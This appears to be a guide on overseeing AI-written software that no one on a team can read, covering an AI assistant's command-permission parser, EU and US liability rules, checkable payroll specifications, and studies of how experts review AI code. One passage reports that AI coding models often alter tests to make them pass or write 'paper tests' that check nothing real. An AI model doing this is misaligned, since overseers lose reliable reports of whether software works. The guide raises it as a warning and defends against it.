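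For an organisation where no one can read the code, the scheme's main weakness is that it specifies how much people should be involved but not what they must be able to detect. Tier 1 requires the approver's name, the times of her review, her reasons and a digital signature. A manager who can't read the code could supply all of these. Kang lists tired or careless approval as a threat and proposes tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change something, but these figures, like other approval records, are easy to misread.

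In *Software 2.0*, the software developer Stannard starts instead from how easily one can check the result. He describes a program whose code he rarely reviews, although a security decision depends on it. The program is a parser that splits computer commands into their grammatical parts for Netclaw, an AI assistant with thousands of active installations. Netclaw asks its user for permission before it runs a command, unless the command fits a pattern that the user has already approved. If the parser splits a command wrongly, Netclaw may run something that nobody approved.

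Stannard gives three reasons why he can let the agents work on this program unsupervised. First, its task is narrow. It identifies the structure of a command but does not judge whether the command is safe, and when a command is too complex to analyse, it stops and warns Netclaw. Second, checking is fast. He has collected thousands of commands with their expected results, many from real use of Netclaw, and the parser gets through thousands of cases in under a minute, so he can repeat the whole collection after every change. Third, he learns of mistakes quickly because he also runs Netclaw, where he tries each new version and adds any failures to the collection.

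Stannard calls this verification and says it aims to be exhaustive, though he concedes that no collection can contain every possible command. Commands from ordinary use are also weak evidence of how the parser would handle one that an attacker wrote to mislead it. A needless question annoys the user at once, but the user sees nothing when Netclaw wrongly skips one. Stannard looks for both mistakes in his trial versions but gives no error rates.

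Stannard's experience also makes his example hard to copy. He once wrote a parser by hand, so he knows where parsers tend to fail and could read the code if he had to. He still advises people to read most AI-written code. He points out that applications for end users involve personal data, passwords and connections to other systems, which are hard to check with reasonable effort.

The two approaches are more similar in practice than they look. Kang's rules would probably put the parser in Tier 2, where the agent also works unattended until release. They differ over a loan threshold, which a bank can easily check against thousands of past applications. Stannard would give that a lot of weight, but Kang requires Tier 1 because the regulator wants a person involved. For an internal forecasting tool whose results nobody can check, Kang's rules allow automatic release, while Stannard's reasoning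 implies that someone should read the code. An organisation needs to consider both a program's consequences, which determine how much assurance it needs, and the ease of checking it, which determines whether it can get that assurance without a human reader.

### Legal duties

The law can overrule an organisation's decision about which software may run without a human reader. Duties under the rules below depend on what a program does, what harm it causes or who supplies it, and seldom on how it was written.

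Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. They must also stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The article does not mention source code.

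The duty in Article 14 concerns AI systems in operation, so software does not fall under it merely because an AI wrote it. The payroll program applies fixed rules, so it is not an AI system. The applicant-ranking program may fall under Article 14 if a trained model does the scoring, because employment is one of the Act's high-risk fields. If the program only adds up points for fixed criteria, it may not be an AI system, and the firm should ask a lawyer.

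Article 14 does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI systems built into products already covered by EU safety legislation.

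Liability for AI-written software changes sooner, under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive expressly counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It defines manufacturers to include anyone who develops a product for their own use, and putting into service includes a first use in the course of business. A firm that has an agent build its payroll program therefore appears to be its manufacturer, even if the firm never sells a copy.

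The directive compensates only private individuals, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover unpaid overtime, a missed job offer, or a leak of customer records as such, although it would cover the loss of a customer's private photographs. People harmed in other ways have to rely on other law, such as employment, contract or data protection law, which the directive leaves in place.

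Where the directive does apply, it may disadvantage a manufacturer that can't explain its software. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court will presume the defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. It must also presume the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows they are likely. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions, but it needs evidence about how its program works. It may also argue that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That test is objective, so the team's inability to read code would not meet it. Member states may also abolish this defence.

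The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It applies to products that a company supplies to others on the EU market in the course of business. Software that a firm builds and uses only in-house therefore seems to fall outside the Act, but if the firm sold its customer database software to other companies, it would have a manufacturer's duties even if AI wrote the code. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting since 11 September 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the reporting duty includes products already on the market, whereas the rest of the Act generally applies to older products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after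 11 December 2027.

In the United States, duties often depend on the sector. The HIPAA Security Rule protects electronic health information held by healthcare providers, other organisations the law covers, and contractors that handle it for them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative safeguards* (2021) requires an accurate and thorough analysis of the risks to this information, regular reviews of activity records such as access logs, and periodic technical evaluations, including after changes that affect security. Another provision limits access to people and programs that have been granted it. A clinic covered by the rule has the same duties whether its scheduling program came from an agent or a large vendor, but it may find an "accurate and thorough" analysis harder without anyone who can inspect the program. The government has proposed a stricter version, and McDermott's *Final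 action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that a decision is now expected in July 2027.

### Whether liability law assumes that somebody looked

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that the law is not ready for software that nobody has read, because product liability, professional licensing and contractual warranties all developed on the assumption that somebody had looked at the work. It discusses StrongDM, a company that makes access management software and whose AI team forbids human code review. If an access system fails because of an error no human saw, it is unclear whether the engineers who designed the process, the company that sold the product or the provider of the AI model should be held responsible.

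The commentary describes two further gaps. If a customer asks how the software was made, the vendor may truthfully answer, for example, that agents wrote it and that it scored above a threshold in tests by other agents, but no industry standard defines what score is good enough. Vendors also still sell software "as is", under contracts whose disclaimers date from a time when programmers read what they shipped. Those disclaimers now cover the absence of any human review.

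The new directive answers much of this for injured consumers in Europe. Liability depends on whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, not on how careful the manufacturer was. The manufacturer is liable for a product that falls short whether ten engineers read the code or none did, and it can't use a contract to exclude or limit that liability towards the injured person. Similarly, the law holds a cannery responsible for a tin that poisons somebody, even though nobody opens every tin before it leaves the factory.

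The reply is weaker in the commentary's own example. StrongDM sells to businesses. If its software let an intruder into a customer's network, the main damage would probably be commercial loss, which the directive doesn't cover, and many of its customers may be outside Europe anyway. Such disputes depend on the contract or on whether the vendor took reasonable care. Whether anyone read the code matters a great deal in judging care. A vendor that had replaced reading with strong independent checks might still persuade a court that it took reasonable care, but Stanford Law School is right that no accepted standard specifies how strong those checks must be.

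The commentary suggests that vendors could eventually offer a warranty based on their testing, stating which scenarios the software had passed and the threshold at which they considered it fit for use. It found no vendor that had done so, partly because insurers have no basis for pricing the risk. Until then, a business buying software whose code no one has read can ask for the same information before it signs, and have the contract specify who pays if an error gets through.

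## Writing down the intended behaviour so that a domain expert can judge it

A buyer can ask which scenarios a program has passed only if somebody has written them down. A firm that uses an agent to build its own software also needs written scenarios, as part of the specification. If nobody on the team can read code, a domain expert has to be able to check the specification against what she knows about the work.

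The request the agent receives is rarely precise enough for this. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program returns 1, 2, 3, 4, while another returns 1, 3, 4 because it drops every number that occurs more than once. Both fit the request. Lahiri proposes intent formalization, in which AI translates the informal request into statements precise enough for a computer to check the program against them.

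### One instruction, two open questions

Suppose a warehouse in the United States tells a coding agent to write a payroll program that pays "time and a half above 40 hours". That instruction leaves open whether paid leave counts towards the 40 hours. An employee who earns $20 an hour, works 36 hours in one week and takes 8 hours of paid leave gets $920 if leave counts and $880 if it doesn't.

The warehouse pays every two weeks. In another pay period, the same employee works 30 hours in the first week and 50 in the second. If the program treats each week separately, she gets $600 + $1,100 = $1,700. If it averages the two weeks, it counts 40 hours a week with no overtime, and she gets $1,600.

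The payroll officer can settle both questions without seeing any code if somebody shows her the figures side by side. She can compare them with old payslips, the staff handbook and the law.

Federal law does not let an employer average hours across two weeks. eCFR's *Overtime Compensation*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, uses the same example of 30 and 50 hours and requires overtime pay for the second week, so the answer is $1,700. Federal overtime is due only when somebody has actually worked more than 40 hours in a week, but an employer may choose to count paid leave as hours worked. eCFR's *Payments That May Be Excluded From the “Regular Rate”* describes this as "permissible (but not required)". The federal minimum is therefore $880, and the warehouse may choose to pay $920. If a contract already promises the higher amount, the warehouse has to pay it, and state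 law may require overtime on another basis, such as hours per day. Assuming that no such state rule applies here and that the handbook counts only hours worked, the answer is $880.

The officer should record the reason with each answer. A future manager is allowed to change the leave policy but not to start averaging, and he couldn't tell this from the amounts alone.

### Scenarios, tables, rules and prohibitions

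Ordinary prose is good for explaining reasons, but a computer can't check a program against it. Lahiri criticises tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit on these grounds, because they organise an agent's work around requirements in everyday language. Several other formats are precise enough for a computer to check a program against and still readable for a payroll officer.

The simplest description is a worked scenario: 36 hours of work and 8 hours of paid leave at $20 an hour give $880. The officer can check it with a calculator, and a computer can run it as a test. But the scenario covers only one case, so a program that gets 37 hours wrong could still pass.

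Given-When-Then sentences also state the circumstances that a bare scenario takes for granted:

- Given an employee who earns $20 an hour, is entitled to overtime pay, and has 36 hours of work and 8 hours of paid leave in the week from Sunday to Saturday,
- when the program calculates her pay for that week,
- then her pay before deductions is $880 and her payslip shows no overtime.

This form suits cases that depend on earlier events, such as a correction to a payslip that has already gone out. Programmers have tools that run such sentences as tests, but somebody has to write code that connects each sentence to the program. If the agent writes that code, the sentence may be right but the test may check something else.

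When several conditions combine, a decision table shows whether any combination is missing. The table below covers employees paid a single rate of $20 an hour with no bonus. In it, h is hours worked in a week and v is hours of paid leave.

| Entitled to overtime? | More than 40 hours worked? | Paid leave? | Pay for the week | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 20h | 38 hours: $760 |
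| Yes | No | Yes | 20h + 20v | 36 hours, 8 of leave: $880 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 800 + 30(h − 40) | 50 hours: $1,100 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 800 + 30(h − 40) + 20v | 42 hours, 8 of leave: $1,020 |
| No, or unclear | Either | Either | Ask the payroll officer | A loader who may be exempt |

Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations. The last row covers four of them, which the original instruction didn't address. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #10* (2008), on warehouses, says that interstate drivers, mechanics and loaders may be exempt from the federal overtime rules. Whether a particular loader is exempt is a legal question that the agent shouldn't guess at.

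A rule that must always hold applies to every payslip, including those for situations that nobody listed. For the employees in the first four rows, such a rule could set a minimum of $20 for each hour worked, plus $10 for each hour above 40 in the same week:

p ≥ 20h + 10 × max(0, h − 40).

Here p is the week's pay without leave pay, and max(0, h − 40) is the number of hours above 40, or zero if there are none. A program that averaged the two weeks would pay $1,000 for the 50-hour week. The rule requires $1,100, so a computer could flag the error even if nobody had anticipated it.

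However, a program that paid everyone a million dollars would also satisfy this rule. Lahiri describes a similar gap in a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and to appear only once in the result. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

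Lahiri proposes checking specifications for two properties, which the officer can do by hand before any program exists. A specification is sound if it accepts correct results and complete if it rejects wrong ones. The minimum-pay rule accepts all four amounts in the table, so it is sound as far as these examples go. To test completeness, she creates eight wrong amounts, one $40 above and one $40 below each correct amount. The rule rejects the four low amounts but accepts the four high ones, so it detects half the errors. If she replaces "≥" with "=", it detects all eight.

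An agent may also add functions that nobody requested, so the specification needs a list of forbidden actions. The payroll program must not:

- remove hours from a timesheet because nobody authorised them in advance;
- replace overtime pay with time off;
- register anyone under 16 as a warehouse worker;
- change an employee's bank account or send a payment.

The first ban follows from the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #23* (2019), under which employees must still be paid for unauthorised overtime. The next two follow from the warehouse fact sheet, and the last is the firm's own precaution. Tests can show that a program breaks a ban, but they can hardly prove that it never will, so where possible the firm should deny the program the permission it would need to take the forbidden action.

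### Boundary cases

Programs often go wrong at the edge of a rule, where one treatment ends and another begins. The officer should work out these cases herself, including some that her decision table leaves out.

| Case at $20 an hour | Correct pay | Plausible wrong result | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 40 hours | $800 | $810 | The 40th hour counts as overtime |
| 40 hours and 15 minutes | $807.50 | $800 | The program drops part-hours |
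| 42 hours of work, 8 of paid leave | $1,020 | $1,000 | Leave pay offsets overtime pay |
| A night shift that runs into the next week | $1,500 for two weeks | $1,480 | The whole shift counts in the first week |
| 46 hours and a $46 production bonus | $1,029 | $1,026 | The overtime rate ignores the bonus |

The error in the third case is to pay 50 hours at $20 and treat the leave pay as covering the overtime premium. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pay for certain idle hours* (2011) does not allow any part of such leave pay to count towards overtime pay that the employer owes.

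In the fourth case, an employee works 30 hours, then a shift from 10 p.m. on Saturday to 6 a.m. on Sunday, and then another 36 hours. The law requires a fixed workweek of 168 hours but lets the employer choose when it begins. At this warehouse it begins at 12 a.m. on Sunday, so two hours of the shift belong to the first week and six to the second. The weekly totals are 32 and 42 hours, so the employee has worked two hours of overtime. A program that assigns the whole shift to the first week gets 38 and 36 hours and finds no overtime.

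A mistake with the bonus is the hardest to spot. "Time and a half" means one and a half times the regular rate, and under the eCFR that rate includes a production bonus. Her regular rate for the week is (46 × 20 + 46) / 46 = $21, so each overtime hour earns $31.50 and her pay is 40 × 21 + 6 × 31.50 = $1,029. The wrong amount is only three dollars lower and looks reasonable, so an officer who didn't know the rule would approve it.

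### Letting an AI system find the questions

The officer could answer the question about leave because somebody had shown her two figures. TiCoder, a research system described in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), looks for such questions automatically. An AI model writes many versions of a program and many possible tests, and the system runs every test on every version. Each test splits the versions into those that pass and those that fail, and its score is the size of the smaller group divided by that of the larger. The system then shows the user the test with the most even split, because either answer will eliminate many versions.

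Suppose the model writes ten versions of the payroll program, of which six count leave towards the 40 hours and four don't. The test "36 hours of work and 8 of leave give $920" scores 4/6, or 0.67, because six versions pass it and four fail. The test "40 hours of work give $800" scores zero because all ten pass it. The system therefore shows the officer the first test. She rejects it, and the system discards the six versions that passed. If one of the other four averages the hours over two weeks, a test with weeks of 30 and 50 hours scores 1/3, and the system uses her answer to discard that version too.

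Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method with 15 programmers, who had to find the one correct program among five. AI had written the four faulty programs, and the correct one came from the same exercise collection as the tasks. Without TiCoder, the programmers succeeded 40% of the time. When they first approved or rejected two tests, so that TiCoder could discard some faulty programs, they succeeded 84% of the time. When they had to supply the correct result for each test themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without TiCoder. Both versions of TiCoder reduced the mental effort that participants reported, and neither significantly changed how long they took.

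Approving a result is easier than working it out, but it may also be a less reliable check. One program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Every participant who saw this answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply it wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved 3 if the system had shown it. But in another task, everyone who saw a wrong result rejected it. For the costliest cases, the payroll officer should still work out the pay before she sees the program's figure. Her mistakes will show up as disagreements with the program, whereas a wrong figure that she approves will go unnoticed.

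Nine of the fifteen participants came from academia, although Lahiri calls the participants professional developers. All of them judged short programming exercises, so the results may not apply to a payroll officer judging pay rules.

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger test in which a program with the correct answers stood in for the user. On one collection of exercises, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 70% to 81% after one yes-or-no answer and to 83% after five, so most of the gain came from the first question. In an earlier evaluation, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), TiCoder needed an average of 1.7 questions on one collection and 1.5 on another to find a test that matched the user's intention. The 2024 study reports an average gain across all models of about 46 percentage points after five questions with corrected results, but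 the figures in its table average between 33 and 34. The simulated user also never made mistakes, so real users would probably gain less. Today's models would need less help with such exercises, but someone would still have to tell them the warehouse's leave policy.

TiCoder generates questions only about points on which the versions differ. If all ten versions leave the bonus out of the overtime rate, every test about bonuses scores zero and the officer never sees the question, so she still needs her own list of boundary cases. Lahiri adds that generating enough versions becomes expensive for larger programs.

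### Acceptance criteria that an AI system drafts

The quickest way to get a specification is to let the AI write it. Teams often call the result acceptance criteria, the conditions software must meet before they accept it. An agent can produce thirty Given-When-Then sentences in a minute, and one may wrongly give $920 for the week with leave. If the payroll officer approves the whole list, the agent writes a program that pays $920, the program passes its test, and the records contain her approval. Her oversight is again nominal, even though she knew enough to find the error.

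Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering*, warn that fluent criteria can leave out important constraints or add unfounded assumptions. They built a prototype that displays drafts from up to four AI models side by side. The reviewer selects criteria, edits them or requests new ones, and the system logs what she does. Where the drafts differ, she has a reason to look more closely, though they could all contain the same misreading. Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that her final submission does not prove the criteria correct or show that everyone concerned agrees with them. In their banking example, the final version still contained similar criteria about updating an account balance. They have no results yet on whether the prototype improves the criteria.

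AI drafts can still be useful. Lahiri reports that rules written by AI models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large software projects. Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, consider AI exceptionally good at suggesting edge cases that people miss. The officer can therefore let the agent suggest cases while she decides the correct results. Before seeing any draft, she writes down the results for the cases she considers most important. The agent then proposes further cases, either without results or with two possible results and the reason for each. To find out whether she still checks the drafts, a colleague can put a few wrong amounts in one and count how many she corrects.

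### Who may change the specification

The payroll officer should be responsible for the pay rules, and the agent should be unable to change them. Bridgeford and colleagues warn that AI models often modify tests to make them pass, and may write "paper tests", which use invented data or dummy functions and check nothing real. They base the warning on their experience with the tools of 2025 and give no count, but the precaution takes little effort. The firm should store the specification where the agent's account has no write permission, because telling the agent to leave it alone is not enough. It should also keep some held-out scenarios where the agent can neither read nor change them. If the agent finds a contradiction, it can report it to the officer. A second person should confirm the officer's changes, since a deadline may tempt anyone to relax a rule that is holding up a release.

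Each rule needs a version number, the date it takes effect, the name of the person who decided it and the reason. Suppose the warehouse decides to count paid leave towards overtime from Sunday, 3 January 2027. In February, an employee points out that the program missed her 8 hours of leave in a December week when she worked 36 hours. The correct pay for that week is still $880 under the old rule, although the same hours in January would give $920. The officer keeps both versions of the rule, because overwriting the old one would make the program pay $40 too much. The team also records which version of the specification it tested each release against.

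Most later requests will be to change existing software. Lahiri counts such changes among the open problems because the user's intention also includes everything that should stay the same. The existing scenarios record part of what should stay the same. If one of them fails after a change, either the agent has broken something or the officer has to revise the scenario deliberately and give it a new version number.

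### Security, fairness and other hard cases

"Nobody outside the payroll office can see wages" is easy to understand but hard to turn into a checkable specification, because it also covers routes to the data that nobody has thought of. The warehouse can specify who may see which records and ban the program from sending wage data to outside addresses. To guard against other routes, it needs an outsider who can read the code or an established product, as with the customer database in the earlier example.

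Another difficulty with fairness is that people disagree about what the result should be. Suppose the program also has to divide ten hours of overtime "fairly" between two employees. One can work all ten, but the other has small children and can work only two. If fairness means equal hours, each gets two, and six hours remain undone. If it means an equal chance, the program offers each of them five hours. The parent accepts two, and the other three go to her colleague, who ends up with eight.

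As with paid leave, the figures make the choice clear, but here the officer may find no regulation or handbook entry that settles it. Lahiri treats the user as the only judge of whether a specification is correct. Here the two employees have at least as much at stake as the officer, and they may want different things. The warehouse can agree on a rule with its staff and test whether the program follows it. Passing that test would not make the rule fair, so the specification should also name someone who hears complaints and has the authority to change the rule.

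## What domain experts catch and miss when they judge behaviour

A specification gives the right results only for the cases somebody thought of, so somebody still has to judge whether the program the agent built behaves acceptably. On a team without programmers, this falls to the domain expert. She can tell a wrong payslip from a right one, but she will catch an error only if it shows up in something she looks at and she notices it. The few studies on this are recent and mostly small, and they suggest that how well experts judge depends heavily on what they get to see.

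### Eight flawed analyses

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten professionals in marketing, sales or business development who used marketing data at work at least once a month but had never worked as programmers or data scientists. An AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote and ran code for eight tasks, using 27 weeks of sales and marketing figures for an imaginary TV company. One task was to explain why sales had peaked on certain dates. Another was to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. The participants read a plain-language account of the AI's method and results, without seeing the code, and listed any shortcomings, including missing steps.

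The conditions were favourable. The researchers checked every explanation against the code by hand and corrected any mismatches. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants first had to restate the method in their own words, and the three who did best received a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee.

Even so, they caught no flaw consistently. Only one of the ten experts noticed each of many flaws, and nobody noticed some that could have led to bad decisions. About seven in ten of the flaws they did find concerned data science, so technical language was not the main obstacle. They also missed problems that their own jobs should have taught them to spot. Most did not notice that the explanation of the sales peaks ignored holidays. When the AI looked for the mix of prices and spending that would maximise sales, it considered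 only values from the company's past. Nobody objected, although spending more on advertising than ever before is an obvious option.

Participants found it easier to spot a wrong step than a missing one. In the first task, the AI had to add variables that would help predict sales, and no participant named one it had missed.

Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked the AI's decisions because they were buried in paragraphs, or accepted them because they couldn't think of an alternative. They ran a second survey with 18 new participants and new AI answers. Some explanations now set out each step separately, and others also gave two alternatives for each step. The clearest effect was on the pricing task, where the AI had tested only $1,000 out of a range of prices. With plain text, 5 of 10 people had noticed this. With separate steps, 8 of 9 did, but when the explanation also listed alternatives,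 only 4 of 9 did.

Virk and Liu think that the alternatives were too technical and may have overwhelmed people. They may be right, but with groups of nine, a gap as large as 8 versus 4 would arise by chance about one time in eight (p = 0.13 by Fisher's exact test). On four of the other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. Separate steps take little effort and probably help with obvious flaws, but it is still unclear whether alternatives help.

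### Reading an explanation and watching the program

The participants in these surveys judged descriptions of what a program had done, not the behaviour itself, and some complained about this. A chief marketing officer assessing a sales forecast objected that "we're just supposed to trust the results". The explanation gave the forecast's mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and actual sales, as about 133,936,095. Few managers could say whether that is good. Its square root, about 11,600, is in the same unit as the sales figures, so a manager could compare it with a normal week. A chart of forecast and actual sales for each week would be clearer still. The experts might have done better with concrete results, though the surveys did not test this.

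Concrete results help only if they reveal the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some had run only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others had the evidence but misread it. These participants were working with code, so the results do not carry over directly to domain experts, but a domain expert who can't read the code has even less information when nothing visibly fails.

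A generic check can miss an error that a check designed for the task would find. Suppose a hotel has an agent write a program to handle cancellations. Guests who cancel at least 48 hours before arrival should get a full refund, those who cancel later should get half, and those who have already arrived should get nothing. Check-in is at 3 p.m., but the program counts back from midnight at the start of the arrival day. The reservations manager cancels a test booking for next month and sees a full refund, which shows little more than that the program runs. A guest who cancels at 10 a.m. on Wednesday for a Friday stay is 53 hours ahead of check-in but only 38 hours ahead of that midnight, so she gets back €100 of the €200 she paid instead of all of it. The manager would find the error only by testing a cancellation made before 3 p.m. on the Wednesday or the Friday.

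### What an AI summary leaves out

The manager could also ask an AI system to explain the code in plain English. It might reply that guests who cancel at least 48 hours before arrival receive a full refund. That explanation matches her request but doesn't mention midnight.

Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, measured how often such summaries match the code. They had a model summarise a program, made a small change to the program's logic and had the model summarise it again in a fresh session. A person then compared the two summaries to see whether they reflected the change. One change made a function return the last element of a collection instead of the smallest. GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest element, apparently because that is what such code usually does.

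GPT-4's summaries of 150 altered versions of 50 programs written by people revealed the change 49.3% of the time. GPT-5.2's summaries revealed it 85.3% of the time, missing 22 changes, and newer models may do better. On a separate set of programs, GPT-4's rate fell with size and complexity, from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for the most complex programs, which do several things at once. Khatib and colleagues did not repeat this second test with GPT-5.2.

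Some of the failed summaries were true of both versions because they left out the detail that had changed. For the hotel manager, such an omission is as bad as a false statement, and she is less able to spot it than the researchers were because she has only one summary and nothing to compare it with. A summary can tell her roughly what a program is for, but she shouldn't approve a refund rule based on one.

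### Translating code by fixed rules

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, try to limit the AI's freedom to paraphrase. Their method is named after literate programming, Donald Knuth's 1984 proposal that people write programs for human readers as well as for machines. The method begins after an AI model has written a Python program.

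Ordinary software first breaks the code into its grammatical parts and turns each part into a readable statement by fixed rules. For the hotel program, the result might look like this:

- hours_left = hours from cancelled_at to 00:00 on arrival_date
- If hours_left ≥ 48, refund = price
- Otherwise, if hours_left ≥ 0, refund = price / 2
- Otherwise, refund = 0

The rules copy conditions, formulas and inputs from the code, so the reference to midnight stays in the text. The translation is mostly mechanical, but programs often call ready-made functions whose names mean little to an outsider. An AI model describes each of these in a short phrase, such as "calculate the distances". The wording for what goes into the function and where its result goes still comes from the fixed rules.

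Next, the system flags places where the text may depart from the request, so that the manager needn't read every line. An AI model splits the request and the text into small units and links those that correspond. It looks for requested steps missing from the program, steps nobody requested, and choices the request left open. Each possible problem becomes a question next to the highlighted line, such as whether the 48 hours should end at midnight or at check-in. The manager can accept the suggested correction, keep the line as it is, or explain what she wants. The system then repairs the code, updates the text, and repeats the process.

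When she has no more corrections, automatic checks test things she can't judge. An AI model checks whether the code uses the ready-made functions properly. A separate tool searches, within set limits, for inputs that would violate a property stated in the text, such as "the refund is never more than the price". If either check fails, the code goes back for repair.

### How much the translated text can reveal

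Yuan and colleagues tested how many errors such a text can expose by having two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, attempt 148 difficult programming tasks. Two experienced programmers then examined each bug and judged that a reader could recognise 156 of DeepSeek's 191 bugs (82%) and 169 of Opus's 203 (83%) from the text alone. The others depended on details of Python that the text could not convey. Nearly half of the recognisable bugs arose because the request left something open and the model made a plausible guess.

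These figures suggest that most errors concern what a program should do, which a domain expert can judge without reading code. But the two programmers had the error messages and tests in front of them, so they knew there was a bug and roughly where. The marketing professionals also had faithful explanations, yet missed many of the flaws in them. The 82% and 83% are best taken as upper limits on what a reader could find in the text.

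Yuan and colleagues then tested the whole method on 1,140 general programming tasks and 30 finance papers whose trading strategies a model had to reproduce in code. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, between 28.7% and 73.2% of programs passed all their tests without the method, compared with between 65.4% and 93.5% with it.

The "user" in this evaluation was an AI model that had seen the reference solution. It could answer only the questions it was asked, but it always had the right answer available, which a real hotel manager would not have. Three independent judges rated the correctness of its answers and of real people's answers. The ratings of the simulated user's answers differed from those of people's answers by about as much as people's differed from one another (a consistency of 0.69 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). But this measure ignores the direction of the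 difference, so it can't show whether the simulated user was right more often than people were.

Eight real people also tried the method, four with professional programming experience and four with little. Each used it on two tasks. On six other tasks, they used three competing methods, including TiCoder, which asks users about test cases. So the method itself was tried only 16 times, eight of them by people with little experience. Its success rate fell between the simulated user's rates with the two models. Participants gave it the highest ratings for finding problems, understanding the code and confidence in using it. The confidence rating is weak evidence, because in *Looks Fine to Me* people were confident even when they missed silent defects.

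The questions also take time. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about 9 questions per general task and 86 per finance task. At one minute each, 86 questions take nearly an hour and a half, and a tired manager may start accepting every suggestion. Between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the code, so she can't safely skip them.

Yuan and colleagues did not test separately whether the text is faithful to the code. They argue that the fixed rules mostly ensure this. Their argument is convincing for conditions and formulas, but less so for the phrases an AI model writes, which could be wrong in the same way as any other AI summary. For those phrases, the manager needs to see results as well as text.

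The method also handles unstated requirements poorly. In one failed task, the tests expected the program to record deleted files with a particular tool, but nothing in the request would have prompted the system to ask about it. If the hotel sells a cheaper non-refundable rate and the manager forgets to say so, the program may refund those guests too, and every line of the text will match her request. To catch the mistake, she would have to notice that the text omits the non-refundable rate, just as the marketing professionals had to notice what was missing.

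### How people check when nobody tells them how

Scientists are a useful comparison because many are domain experts who use AI to write code for their own work. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts from researchers, nearly all in the United States. Each account described one task and how the researcher had decided that the AI's output was acceptable, and could mention several checks.

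| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart it produced | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

The researchers also rated their confidence in their own evaluation. These ratings were not reliably related to which checks they reported or how many. They were more closely related to how much the researchers trusted the tool and how confident they were that they could do the task alone. An organisation therefore learns little by asking an expert whether she is sure, and should instead ask what she compared the result with.

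O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that stay within the exchange between a person and her AI tool from checks that use something at least partly independent. The first kind includes running the code, looking at the output and asking the same AI for an explanation. The second includes using a known result, a calculation by hand or a colleague's review. One researcher made two small data files for which the answer was easy to work out and ran the program on them. A hotel manager could do the same.

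The accounts date from July and August 2025, when few of the researchers used agents that run and repair their own code. They include only what people remembered and thought worth mentioning, so the true shares are probably higher. A quick look is sometimes enough, for instance when the task is to change the colours of a chart.

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who practise vibe coding, which means describing software in ordinary language, judging it mainly by running it, and asking the AI again when something goes wrong. Professional developers, novices and people with no programming background each made up a third of the participants. The three groups had similar views of the weaknesses of AI-generated code but responded to them differently. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it. The only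 participants who said they never checked it were people with no programming background. That group was also the most likely to give up on a fault because they couldn't understand the code.

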